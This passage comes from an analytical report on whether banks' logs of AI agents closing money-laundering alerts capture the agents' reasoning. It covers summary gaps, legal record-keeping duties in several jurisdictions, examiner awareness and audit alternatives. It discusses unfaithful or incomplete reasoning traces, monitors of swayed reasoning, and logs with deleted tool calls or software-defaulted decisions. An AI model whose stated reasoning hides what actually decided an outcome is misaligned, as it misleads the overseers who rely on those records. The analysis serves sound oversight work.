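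A bank's quality staff sample closed alerts to find wrong closures, so the last column is the relevant one for them. Unlike these participants, they can check an answer independently, for example by repeating the sales query. The full trace would be most useful to them if it showed which query to repeat, as "No sales figures for this year" does, but a summarizer can easily drop that detail.

### Two gaps, one after the other

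Both the full trace and the summary can omit decisive factors, meaning factors without which the agent would have chosen a different disposition. If the trace includes a share *t* of these factors and the summary keeps a share *k* of those, the log shows *t* × *k* of all decisive factors.

With invented values of *t* = 60% and *k* = 50%, the log would show 30% of the decisive factors. No one has measured either number for alert review, but these values are not outlandish. The models in Young's hint experiments acknowledged roughly 40% to 90% of the hints, and the two models in the conversation study kept 42.6% and 81.7% of the key facts.

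When a summary doesn't mention something, that may be only weak evidence that it wasn't decisive. Suppose that 1,000 customer files contain a relationship manager's note asking staff to avoid unnecessary queries, and that the note was decisive in 200 of the resulting closures, or 20%. Suppose also that the summaries mention the note in 30% of the closures where it was decisive and never mention it in the rest. Then 60 summaries mention the note and 940 don't. The note was decisive in 140 of those 940 cases, so the chance that it was decisive falls only from 20% to about 15% when the summary doesn't mention it.

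In general, if *p* is the chance that the factor mattered before anyone reads the summary, the chance after finding no mention of it is:

*p*(1 − *tk*) / (1 − *ptk*)

The table keeps *p* at 20% and varies the two gaps.

| Decisive factors in the trace (*t*) | Share of those kept (*k*) | Decisive factors in the log | Chance that an unmentioned factor mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% (no summary) | 0% | 20% |
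| 60% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 60% | 80% | 48% | 12% |
| 60% | 100% (full trace) | 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 12% |
| 90% | 100% (full trace) | 90% | 2% |

If the trace records 60% of what matters, even a perfect summary that doesn't mention the manager's note would leave a 9% chance that the note influenced the decision. A poor summarizer does the most damage when the trace is good. At *t* = 90%, the note's absence from the full trace would nearly rule out its influence, but its absence from a summary that keeps half of what the trace records would leave a 12% chance.

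The calculation assumes that a summary is equally likely to mention any decisive factor, although a summarizer may well keep a large sum of money and drop a remark about the customer. It also assumes that the summary never adds a factor that the trace lacks and never mentions one that did not matter. The last assumption favors the summaries, because models mention plenty of things that make no difference. If the summaries also mentioned the note in 10% of the 800 cases where it was irrelevant, 860 summaries would omit it, and the chance that it was decisive in one of those cases would be 140/860, or about 16%. A mention would also be weaker evidence, because the note would have been decisive in only 60 of the 140 cases where it was mentioned, or 43%.

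## What the rules require a bank to record

A bank whose log shows only 30% of the decisive factors has broken the law only if a rule required it to record the rest. Record-keeping rules can cover the evidence behind a decision, the decision itself, or the reasoning that connects them. In the restaurant case, the evidence is the nine deposits, the customer file and the other search results, including the "no data" at call 4. The decision is the closure, and the reasoning is whatever led the agent to treat last year's figures as good enough.

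US regulations are binding, and supervisors can penalize a bank that breaks them. Guidance describes practices that supervisors consider sound, but a bank does not break the law merely by departing from it.

### The US guidance that leaves agents out

Model risk is the chance that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. The main US text on model risk was guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. All three agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026.

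The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. That definition excludes software that only follows fixed rules. The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving". The new guidance therefore doesn't cover the filter that raised the restaurant alert, which follows a fixed rule, or the agent that closed it.

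The agencies also rescinded a 2021 statement on how the old guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems. They did not replace it, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Monitoring software that scores customers statistically is now covered by the general guidance, without the 2021 clarifications on duplicate testing and rapid updates.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank was expected to document a model's design, assumptions and limits well enough for an outsider to understand how the model worked, but not to record how it reached each output. Later changes therefore did not remove any duty to log reasoning.

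According to Orrick, the new guidance's principles still apply when a bank cannot get the information it requests from a model's developer. This would seem to cover a vendor that withholds the full trace, but only for models within the guidance's scope. For agents, Orrick tells banks to rely on their broader risk management.

The amount of relief the exclusion gives is disputed. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents. It adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the 2011 guidance, despite its label, was a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

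The new guidance says that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, though a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner could therefore still object to an agent that nobody checks, but only on one of those grounds. A missing reasoning field is not obviously a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

In April the agencies also promised a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request is a public call for comments that can lead to new rules. None seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so there are no official questions yet that might show whether the agencies are thinking about reasoning records.

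The gap extends beyond the United States. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, refers institutions to the new US guidance in its draft practices for AI. XSOC Corp, which commented on the draft, pointed out that it directs institutions to this guidance for generative and agentic AI, although the guidance covers neither.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

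The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026 with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the current official term for AI, following a recent executive order, and does not mean that a system is superhuman. The bulletin introduced a sixteen-component framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI, which the OCC says applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out.

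One component of the OCC's framework, "Documentation & Auditability", belongs to a group meant to provide evidence that a bank's controls keep working. It can't require banks to log reasoning, because the framework imposes no duties. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not even expected to assess themselves against it.

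The framework may still influence how closely an examiner looks at an agent. The OCC suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives them and how much human oversight they have, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The restaurant's bank lets its agent close alerts without sign-off, so it has given its agent more agency than a bank whose investigators approve every closure.

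Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may document before it deploys an agent: the agent's purpose, the data it can access, the actions it can take and the circumstances that call for human review. The bank may also consider how it manages the data an agent creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs. A vendor summary would fall in that category, but so would the case note and the list of tool calls.

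The framework comes closest to addressing reasoning in its discussion of compliance, where it warns that an AI system's opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. That gives a bank a reason to think about explanations, but the bank could explain the restaurant closure by citing the evidence, the assumption about turnover and the rule the agent applied.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

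### Bank Secrecy Act records

The Bank Secrecy Act rules bind a bank whether a person or an agent reviews an alert. They require a written compliance program with internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training, according to UNC School of Law's *AI, AML, and Digital Assets*. Independent testing requires records that let someone else check the work.

The record-keeping rules mainly cover customers and transactions. Banks must generally keep the required records for five years. These include deposit slips for amounts above $100, which must show the amount of cash, so the bank must keep evidence of all nine deposits. The rules have no similar requirement for the reasoning behind a closed alert.

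When a bank files a suspicious activity report, it must keep a copy of the report and its supporting documentation for five years and produce the documentation when FinCEN, law enforcement or a supervisor asks for it. FinCEN explained in 2007 that supporting documentation means the documents or records that helped the bank decide it had to file. Its examples include transaction records, emails and recordings.

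If the agent had escalated the restaurant alert and an investigator had read the vendor summary before recommending a report, the summary would have helped with the decision, and the bank should probably keep it. If nobody had read the summary, it would be hard to argue that it had helped anyone, since the agent never reads it either. A summary of doubtful accuracy could therefore become a legally required record because a person relied on it.

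The full trace is harder to classify because it helped the agent decide to escalate, but the bank never received it in readable form. FinCEN's definition long predates encrypted records of software reasoning, and it does not settle whether the bank must keep the encrypted copy. A cautious bank would keep it, since filing a report already requires the bank to keep many other records.

The requirements are looser for alerts that end without a report. Under the joint FAQ guidance of October 2025, documentation is optional and a short statement will usually do, though a complicated investigation may call for more. The restaurant agent's 150-token case note would probably be enough, even though it omits the fact that the turnover figure is a year old.

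Under the same answers, transactions close to the $10,000 threshold do not require a report unless the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer arranged them to avoid the reporting rules (structuring). This makes the restaurant closure easier to defend.

### Confidentiality and outside suppliers

Suspicious activity reports are confidential, which affects where a bank can keep reasoning text. This confidentiality does not cover the underlying facts and transactions, so the bank could give a court the restaurant's deposit records in a private lawsuit. It would have to withhold a passage in which the agent considers recommending a report.

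Reasoning text, such as a vendor summary, may combine an ordinary calculation with a confidential conclusion in one sentence, as in "The deposits average $4,071 a day, so I won't recommend a report." A bank that stores such text needs tighter access controls than it does for the deposit records alone, and it must watch what it sends to a tracing tool or an outside supplier.

The banking agencies' joint 2023 guidance on outside suppliers also still matters, and the OCC's website still linked to it in November 2026. A bank remains responsible for work it outsources, and the guidance suggests negotiating rights to audit the supplier and obtain records. In those negotiations, a bank could ask for the full trace, or for the vendor's help in decrypting an old one. But the guidance gives the bank only an argument for its request. If the vendor refuses, the bank must decide whether it can manage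 the risk with the records it does get.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules on logs only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs should help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and follow how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer (here, the bank) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the other records that financial law requires.

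An event is something like a tool call, an error or a disposition. The Act lists minimum log contents for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. They don't have to include the system's reasoning. A log of the restaurant agent's six calls, with times and results, would be much like the logs Article 12 describes.

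The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

A bank's alert-review agent is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. Reviewing an alert is not a credit assessment, so the bank does not need the exception. The annex also covers certain systems used by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities. A bank could give its findings to the authorities, but it reviews alerts to meet its own legal duty, not on their behalf.

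The classification depends on the agent's intended use, so a bank has to reassess it whenever it uses an agent for a new purpose. If the agent's conclusions about the restaurant owner fed into a score that decided whether the owner got a personal loan, the credit category might apply.

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation is more relevant, and it goes further than US law. From July 10, 2027, banks will have to keep a record of their assessments of possibly suspicious activity. The record must include the information and circumstances considered and the result, whether or not the bank reports anything. The closed restaurant alert would presumably need such a record.

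"Circumstances considered" is the closest EU wording to a requirement to record reasoning. The case note doesn't mention that the sales figures were missing, which is plainly a circumstance of the decision, so a supervisor could fairly call the record incomplete. But the bank could fix this without the full trace or a vendor summary by adding a line to the note: "This year's sales figures were unavailable; the comparison uses last year's."

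A different law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), covers access to the vendor. It has governed technology risk at EU financial firms since January 2025. If a technology vendor supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, its appointed auditor and its supervisor rights to access, inspect and audit the vendor. A function can qualify as important because its failure would seriously impair the bank's compliance with financial law, and reviewing money-laundering alerts plausibly meets that test.

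DORA's audit rights could be a European bank's best legal route to a full trace. The bank could argue that it can't audit a service that closes alerts if it can't see what the service wrote while closing them. The vendor could answer that DORA concerns its security, reliability and controls, and does not entitle a customer to decrypted reasoning from every request. The vendor probably has the better argument on ordinary requests, since DORA doesn't require records of individual alerts. The bank could more easily justify auditing how the summarizer works, including its prompt and test results.

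### Singapore

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk management that cover generative AI and AI agents. In January 2026, Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a governance framework specifically for agents. It emphasizes human accountability, technical controls and limits on what agents can do.

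Neither the agent framework nor the MAS guidelines create a firm duty to log reasoning. The framework is voluntary, so a recommendation to record an agent's reasoning would not be a legal requirement. MAS guidelines are not binding in the way its formal notices are, though MAS may consider how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's risk.

The binding text is MAS Notice 626, an older notice on money laundering. It requires banks to inquire, as far as possible, into the background and purpose of unusual transactions and to document their findings. A bank that reports transactions to the authorities must also keep its internal findings and analysis.

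The word "analysis" comes closer to meaning reasoning than any term in the US rules. But for decades banks have met this requirement with investigators' notes, and nobody expected those notes to record the investigator's every thought. An agent's note that states the facts, the comparison and the doubtful assumption would seem to meet it too. The restaurant note contains only the comparison, which it states weakly.

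### The claim that reasoning must be logged

Companies that sell AI tools often tell banks that audit trails are now compulsory. Superblocks' *AI Audit Trail* says they have moved "from optional to mandatory" and cites Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act. It also cites the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, though that framework is voluntary. Monitaur, another vendor, is more cautious. Its *Governing generative and agentic AI under SR 26-2* (the Federal Reserve's number for the April guidance) says that firms without a governance structure spanning these frameworks have "no single standard to point to" when they build an audit trail for examiners.

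An audit trail need not include reasoning, either. Superblocks defines it as a record of everything an AI system does, and gives as examples prompts, outputs, the data accessed, the users involved and human approvals. A bank could record all of these for the restaurant alert and leave the reasoning column empty. The claim that regulators require "the reasoning" is stronger and depends on several further assumptions.

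The general anti-money-laundering rules are binding and apply to the agent's work. The newer texts written with AI in mind mostly don't meet both conditions. The April guidance excludes agents, the OCC framework is not binding, and the AI Act's logging rules probably do not cover alert review.

That rule would also have to require a record when the agent closes an alert. Here the jurisdictions differ.

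| Rules | Evidence | Decision to close an alert | The agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Bank Secrecy Act rules | Transaction records, and supporting documents if the bank files a report | No duty to document | Not mentioned, though text that helped with a report may count as a supporting document |
| EU AI Act, if the system is high-risk | Logged events | Would probably appear among the events | Not mentioned |
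| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, from July 2027 | Information and circumstances considered | Result required | Not mentioned |
| DORA | No rule on individual alerts | No rule on individual alerts | Audit rights might help a bank obtain it |
| Singapore's Notice 626 | Findings on unusual transactions | Findings required for unusual transactions | "Analysis" required if the bank reports |

The required record would then have to contain reasons as well as evidence and a result. Legislators can require reasons explicitly when they want them. US credit law, for example, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the main specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. No equivalent rule covers a closed money-laundering alert. The European and Singaporean wording comes closer, but a decent written rationale could satisfy it.

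Finally, the reasons would have to be the model's own intermediate text, which none of the binding rules in the table requires. A supporter of the claim could reply that the rules predate reasoning models, and that a record of the "circumstances considered" is worthless if it doesn't show what the agent actually considered. This is a serious argument for better records but a weaker one about what the law now requires, because that text can also leave out what influenced the decision, and human investigators have never had to supply anything comparable.

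Supervisors could use general duties to require better records, but not necessarily the agent's reasoning trace. If a bank's agent closed thousands of alerts and the bank could not show what evidence the agent had used, an examiner could reasonably say that the bank's internal controls or independent testing had failed. The bank could fix this by saving the tool results and requiring the agent to state its assumptions, so the examiner would need another reason to insist on the trace.

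If a bank had a duty to keep the agent's reasoning, a vendor summary would be an odd way to satisfy it, because the agent may not have written the summary. A bank that believed the law required "the reasoning" would have to conclude that its 800-token summary of a 4,000-token trace fell short, and it would need the vendor's help to fix this.

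## Whether examiners know who wrote the logged reasoning

An examiner who samples the restaurant alert may find this sentence in a column headed `reasoning`: "I'm comparing the deposits with the restaurant's turnover." The examiner might know that the text came from an AI system, that it summarizes something longer, and that a separate summarizer wrote it. An examiner can easily know one of these facts without the others, and each changes what the sentence seems to show about the missing sales figures.

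| What the examiner knows | Why the text seems not to mention the missing figures |
|---|---|
| An AI system produced the text | The agent never noticed the gap |
| The text is also a summary | The agent may have noticed the gap but thought it too minor to include |
| A separate summarizer wrote the summary | The summarizer may have dropped the gap, whatever the agent made of it |

An examiner who knows that the text is a summary but assumes the agent wrote it can still mistake an omission for the agent's own judgment of what mattered. The agent had no say in what the summary left out.

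This mistake can lead a bank to fix the wrong thing. Suppose an examiner samples 50 closed alerts, and in 20 of them a search returned no data. The agent's traces mention the missing data in 16 of those cases, but the summarizer includes it in only 8 summaries. An examiner who takes the summaries for the agent's reasoning will conclude that the agent overlooked missing data 12 times, when its traces omit it only 4 times. The bank may then spend months rewriting the agent's instructions, even though the summarizer caused 8 of the 12 omissions.

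### What is known about examiners

None of the audits and surveys below was designed to measure whether examiners know who wrote the reasoning text in a log, so they are only indirect evidence. Direct evidence would be a survey of examiners on this question, a training course or exam manual that explains vendor summaries, or an enforcement order that discusses one. It is unclear whether any agency's training material covers the point.

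Examiners will usually know that an AI system produced the text, because the bank will tell them that an agent handled the alert. The style may also reveal it. Datta (2026), in *An AI Compliance Exam Has Almost Nothing to Do With Your AI*, reports that Sarah Beth Felix, an anti-money-laundering consultant, can instantly spot AI-written suspicious activity reports about structuring, which describe how the customer moved the money but not why. This is one consultant's experience, retold by an executive at the compliance software company Unit21. Recognizing AI writing also doesn't identify the model that wrote it.

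The other two facts require some technical knowledge. For *Financial Technology* (2023), GAO, the congressional auditor, reviewed 181 job descriptions for staff who oversee financial technology or make policy on it at five federal regulators. Only 18 of them, about 10%, expressly required knowledge of financial technology. GAO also held 16 focus groups with 90 staff, and fewer than half of them said they had skills in the field.

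These numbers are suggestive at best, because financial technology covers far more than AI, the focus groups were not a representative sample, and a job description doesn't show what someone has learned since taking the job. But the agencies had no better numbers because they had not systematically collected data on their staff's skills. GAO recommended that all five do so and still listed those recommendations as open in its 2025 updates. The Federal Reserve had made some progress, and in November 2025 it gave GAO a skills assessment from one of its programs and evidence of staff training that included AI.

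GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a somewhat better picture, reporting that regulators had trained supervisory staff on how banks use AI, including generative AI. The OCC had also issued 17 "matters requiring attention" (formal demands that a bank correct a problem) over AI since fiscal year 2020, so its examiners do find faults in banks' AI systems.

The OCC also reviewed AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023 and found that some rated their AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent checks. But the review ended before reasoning models came out, so it could not have covered vendor summaries. The regulators told GAO they were not using generative AI for supervision, so examiners also had little chance to learn about these summaries from their own tools.

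Staff losses may slow examiners in learning who wrote the logged reasoning. The FDIC inspector general's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026) reports that the agency's staff fell by 20% in 2025, from over 6,300 to just over 5,000. New examiners train for three years, so someone who finished in early 2026 had started before any of the main vendors sold a reasoning model. However, the staffing figures cover the whole agency, not just examiners, and an experienced examiner can read a vendor's documentation in an afternoon.

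US banking agencies have legal authority to examine certain services that technology companies provide to banks. If that authority covered a model vendor, examiners could also ask the vendor how its summarizer works. The FDIC's Office of Inspector General could not tell whether the agency's exams of the largest service providers were effective, because the program had no measurable goals. Another inspector general's report, quoted in PYMNTS's *Inspector General Report Points to Banks' Cybersecurity Risks*, warned that outsourced anti-money-laundering compliance may need "examiners with different skillsets".

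Some people close to supervision clearly understand part of the problem. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn that a reasoning model's explanation may look human without reflecting how the model reached its answer. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the paper, but the views are those of its writers, not the institution. Their discussion of language models covers this gap between explanation and computation, but not the further gap that opens when a second model rewrites the explanation. A supervisor who had learned about reasoning models from this discussion would rightly be sceptical of the restaurant text but could still be wrong about its author.

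Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also want documentation of high-impact models to help supervisors assess why a model made a specific prediction. A bank that logs vendor summaries might be tempted to offer them for this purpose. The paper concludes that authorities must train their staff to understand what firms submit, which it calls "no trivial task".

### How often AI comes up in an exam

Compliance companies sometimes say that examiners now ask about AI in every exam. Backbase's *How banks prove accountability for an AI agent's decision* (2026), a blog post by a banking software company, claims that the OCC and the Federal Reserve have made AI a standing question in routine exams since June 2026, but cites no source. The post also says that the EU's high-risk AI rules become enforceable in August 2026, although the EU has postponed them.

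The claim about exams probably goes back to a June 2026 Reuters story, which appeared in The Daily Record as *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). Three unnamed people told Reuters that the two agencies had begun asking in routine exams how banks use AI in higher-risk areas, such as lending, customer checks and sanctions screening. The Federal Reserve declined to comment and the OCC did not respond. Only one of the three people said that AI was part of every exam, but *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026), a Quartz article based on the Reuters story, attributed that claim to all three.

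Officials gave GAO a more modest account in 2025, saying that examiners typically review a bank's AI if their planning identifies it as a relevant risk. Practice may have changed since then, so the Reuters story could be right. It is fairly safe to say that US examiners ask about AI in some routine exams, but there isn't good evidence that they do so in all of them.

Reuters reported that examiners ask about the data AI tools can reach, human oversight, "kill switches" for shutting a system down, and the standards that vendors and their subcontractors meet. None of these questions is directly about who wrote the reasoning in a log. A bank's answers about its vendors could reveal that, but only if someone at the bank knew enough to mention the summarizer. In a May 2026 speech, the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision was still asking how the expectations for outside suppliers should apply to AI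 tools that vendors provide (Federal Reserve, 2026).

### Whether the bank could tell them

An examiner who is unsure who wrote the logged reasoning can ask the bank, but the bank may not know either. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used or planned to use, and 34% a "complete understanding". The firms attributed the gaps largely to models from outside suppliers, which made up 64% of AI uses in risk and compliance, compared with a third overall.

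The 2026 survey, which about 100 firms completed, asked about outside suppliers more directly. Only 24% of firms said they understood third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on vendor assurances, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed a Financial Times report. Outside suppliers provided AI for 53% of the systems firms considered most important, as Wraight (2026) also reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

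The 24% and the earlier 34% do not show a decline, because the 2024 question covered all of a firm's AI and the 2026 figure covers only third-party systems. Firms also rated their own understanding, so a compliance manager could sincerely claim to understand an alert agent deeply and still wrongly believe that the `reasoning` column contains the agent's reasoning.

### How a summary comes to look like the agent's reasoning

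This confusion can arise without anyone being dishonest. Anthropic's field is called `thinking`, and a gateway may move OpenAI's labelled summary into `reasoning_content`, which the bank's database may shorten to `reasoning`. By the time the bank exports the restaurant file for an exam, the word "summary" is gone, and the wording "I'm comparing the deposits" gives no sign of a second author.

People who work with these systems can miss it too. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* (2026), McCanna describes opening the session logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves to disk. He wanted to read the model's reasoning but found a 600-character signature and no text. He read the documentation only afterward, and learned that customers get a summary and that the full version requires an enterprise agreement. He found the documentation's wording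 indirect and easy to miss, and advised readers to know all this before promising anyone an audit trail.

McCanna's experience is one example from software development, and it doesn't show how many bank examiners share his earlier assumption. But he checked the documentation because the field was empty. If it had held a fluent paragraph about his code, he would have had less reason to look anything up. A bank that requests summaries no longer has that empty field in its log to alert examiners.

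Some compliance vendors encourage this assumption. Datta suggests that banks ask whether an AI tool can explain every decision "in a form my investigators can read and an examiner would accept". That is a reasonable request, but a fluent vendor summary could appear to satisfy it without being the agent's own account. Datta's list of what should hold up in an exam is more useful: the data the system looked at, what it found, what it concluded, how sure it was, what it recommends and why. In the restaurant case, the tool calls and the disposition cover most of that list. The agent's confidence and reasons have to come from some text, and the bank should know which text that is.

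Backbase uses "reason" differently. Its product attaches a reason code to each action, along with the limits the bank has set for the agent. The code can show which policy allowed the agent to act, but it doesn't record the model's thinking. Two vendors could therefore both promise an examiner "the reason" and deliver quite different things.

### Whether a plausible explanation misleads its reader

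The restaurant summary reads as if a competent investigator wrote it, which may make its omission harder to notice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list plausible but misleading explanations among the known limits of explanation techniques, and cite Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) on how such explanations can manipulate users' trust.

The two reading experiments discussed earlier, *Critical or Compliant?* and the one by Palod and colleagues, suggest the same thing. But neither tested bank examiners, who are trained to doubt what a bank tells them and can ask for the underlying records.

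It is also unclear how much the label on the text matters. An agency could test this cheaply by giving two groups of examiners the same closed alerts with the same text, headed "Agent's reasoning" for one group and "Summary written by a different model" for the other. If both groups caught the same number of bad closures, the confusion about authorship would probably do little harm.

### The case that it doesn't matter

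Examiners may never rely on this text. Datta describes a conversation with Eric Ellis, a former examiner who now runs anti-money-laundering work at Fifth Third Bank. When bankers told Ellis they were using AI, he asked what problem they were solving and what had changed, and told them to show him the outputs. He did not care about the architecture. Model validation, independent testing and sample reviews followed. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, likewise argues that examiners care about what happens to a model's outputs.

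This fits the FFIEC manual's emphasis on process. An examiner working this way would make little use of the `reasoning` column. They would open the restaurant file, see "no data" at call 4, read the case note and ask how the agent knew the turnover.

This reply is convincing for a single alert but weaker if the bank uses the text as part of a control. Suppose the bank's quality staff score the `reasoning` column each month and report that the agent's reasoning was sound in 98% of sampled alerts. An examiner who accepts that figure is relying on vendor summaries, perhaps without having read one. The examiner also relies on them if the bank uses the text to choose which closures get a second look, because a reassuring summary could keep the restaurant out of the sample.

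### Questions that would reveal the text's origin

An examiner doesn't need to understand language models in detail to find out who wrote the text. These questions would do most of the work:

1. **Which field of the vendor's response does this text come from, and how does the vendor describe that field?** "It's the model's thinking" only repeats the label. The bank should be able to produce the vendor's documentation for the version it used.
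2. **Which model wrote the text, and which model closed the alert?** If the vendor doesn't identify its summarizer, the bank should say so.
3. **How many reasoning tokens did the vendor report, and how long is the text?** For the restaurant, the answer would be 4,000 and 800, so the column can't hold the full trace.
4. **What could have changed the text before it reached this log?** The answer should cover the gateway, any supplier's software, and any program that fills in missing explanations.
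5. **What does an empty field mean?** It can have several causes, and the bank should be able to say which one applies.
6. **Who at the bank uses this text, and for what decisions?** If the answer includes quality scores or the choice of samples, the examiner should test how much those depend on the summaries.
7. **Can the bank answer the same questions for an alert from 18 months ago?** The agent may have used a different model then, with different default settings.

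An examiner with little time could instead ask for one complete, unaltered vendor response and the bank's own record of the same alert. If the response has a field called `summary`, or reports five times as many tokens as the text contains, the examiner can ask whether the logged reasoning is a summary written by the vendor.

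## Whether a summary is enough for an audit, and what else a bank can keep

An auditor who knows who wrote the restaurant summary still has to decide whether its gaps matter. There is a reasonable argument that they don't. The auditor has to judge whether the evidence supports the disposition, and the bank can log all of that evidence: what it gave the agent, what the agent requested and what came back. The auditor can then check the closure directly, using the summary only to find the right place to look. A poor summary slows the auditor down but does not change their conclusion.

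The restaurant case supports this in part. Call 4 returned no data and the case note mentions turnover, so anyone who compares the two can see without a summary that the turnover in the note cannot be this year's. They can't tell whether the agent noticed the missing data, but the bank should reopen the alert either way.

The answer would help the bank repair the agent. If the agent noticed the gap and carried on, the bank should forbid the assumption. If it overlooked the empty result, the bank should make the search tool report missing data more prominently. Even here, reasoning text may matter less than expected. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), a study of a financial research agent already in use, traced only about one fix in five to the model and the rest to the software around it.

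### Where the argument fails

Sometimes the same evidence can justify either closing an alert or escalating it. Suppose the agent closes these borderline alerts when a relationship manager has written something friendly in the file, and escalates the others. Each closure could pass an audit when reviewed individually, but the bank would still be treating customers improperly.

The argument also depends on the log being complete, which an auditor can't tell by looking at it. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran two small models 48 times on invented reconciliation tasks and then deleted tool calls from the records. With every call deleted, the records were still well formed and repeated runs still agreed perfectly. A check for required tools caught the deletions in only half of the runs, because the tasks in the other half had no required tools. Comparing each record with a separate list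 of calls, kept by the program that ran them, caught the deletions in every run. A bank could make the same comparison by having its ledger system keep its own list of the agent's queries.

Even a complete log doesn't show what influenced the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent closes the restaurant alert because of the manager's note about avoiding unnecessary queries. The log shows that the agent received the note, but not that the note had any effect. The note may also have stopped the agent from asking the restaurant for current sales figures, and the log has no entry for a query the agent never made.

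Li and colleagues studied a similar influence, a false statement that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. A monitoring model that read the traces classified all 22 test cases correctly as swayed or not. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well, because the swayed answers were the wrong ones. An auditor reviewing the restaurant alert has no answer key like the researchers', and closing the alert may be right with or without the note.

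The summary is weak evidence here too. With the invented rates used earlier, a summary that doesn't mention the note lowers the chance that the note was decisive only from 20% to about 15%. So a bank can check the evidence without a good summary, but it can't rely on one to rule out an improper influence. A full trace would help somewhat, though traces also omit influences.

### A complete record of what the agent had

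The most useful record a bank can keep is the agent's full inputs: its instructions, the alert, every document as it stood that day, and every query with its exact wording, result and any error. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order three times but worded one search differently the first time. That search found nothing, while the other two found an entry about 50 earlier cases. The restaurant's "no data" could have a similar cause, such as a misspelled business name, and only the wording of the query would reveal it.

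The bank can't rebuild this record later by running the alert again. When GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated invented compliance and data tasks, they reached the same decision 94–95% of the time, but had exactly the same calls and results only 45–52% of the time.

The record should also show when ordinary software, rather than the model, entered a decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes test software that entered "investigate" whenever it could not read a decision in a model's answer on a compliance case. The saved records did not distinguish these entries from real decisions. If a bank's software defaulted to "close" in the same way, the log would contain closures that no agent or person had decided on.

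Storing all this is fairly cheap, though the bank has to protect another copy of the customer's data. The main limit is that the record shows what information the agent had but not which parts of it the agent used.

### A rationale tied to documents

A bank can ask the agent to cite a logged document for every claim in its written rationale. For the restaurant, the note might read: "Nine deposits total $85,500 (call 1). This year's sales are unavailable (call 4), so I compared the deposits with last year's (call 3). Nothing in the file explains why every deposit was below $10,000." This is about as short as the original note and much more useful. It also doesn't require a transcript of the model's reasoning, which some Claude models may refuse to give, because the bank is asking for evidence instead.

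In the design by Torres and colleagues, ordinary software checks that each cited document exists and that the draft's amounts and dates match it. If a check fails, the software sends the draft back and identifies the specific error, such as a wrong total. The bank should keep the rejected drafts, because the corrected note may not show that the agent first got the total wrong.

A citation can be real and still have nothing to do with the decision. Torres and colleagues call such citations decorative and test for them by removing an important document and running the case again. The model should then stop citing the document and adjust its reasons or decision.

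| System | Cited documents that exist | Proper response when a key document is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model without document retrieval | 62% | 39% |
| Model with retrieved documents | 96% | 57% |
| The same, with checks that change facts in the case | 98% | 76% |

These results come from synthetic data, so a bank's own figures could differ. But a system whose citations were almost all real failed the removal test in 43% of cases, and a bank that only checked whether the cited documents existed would have missed those failures.

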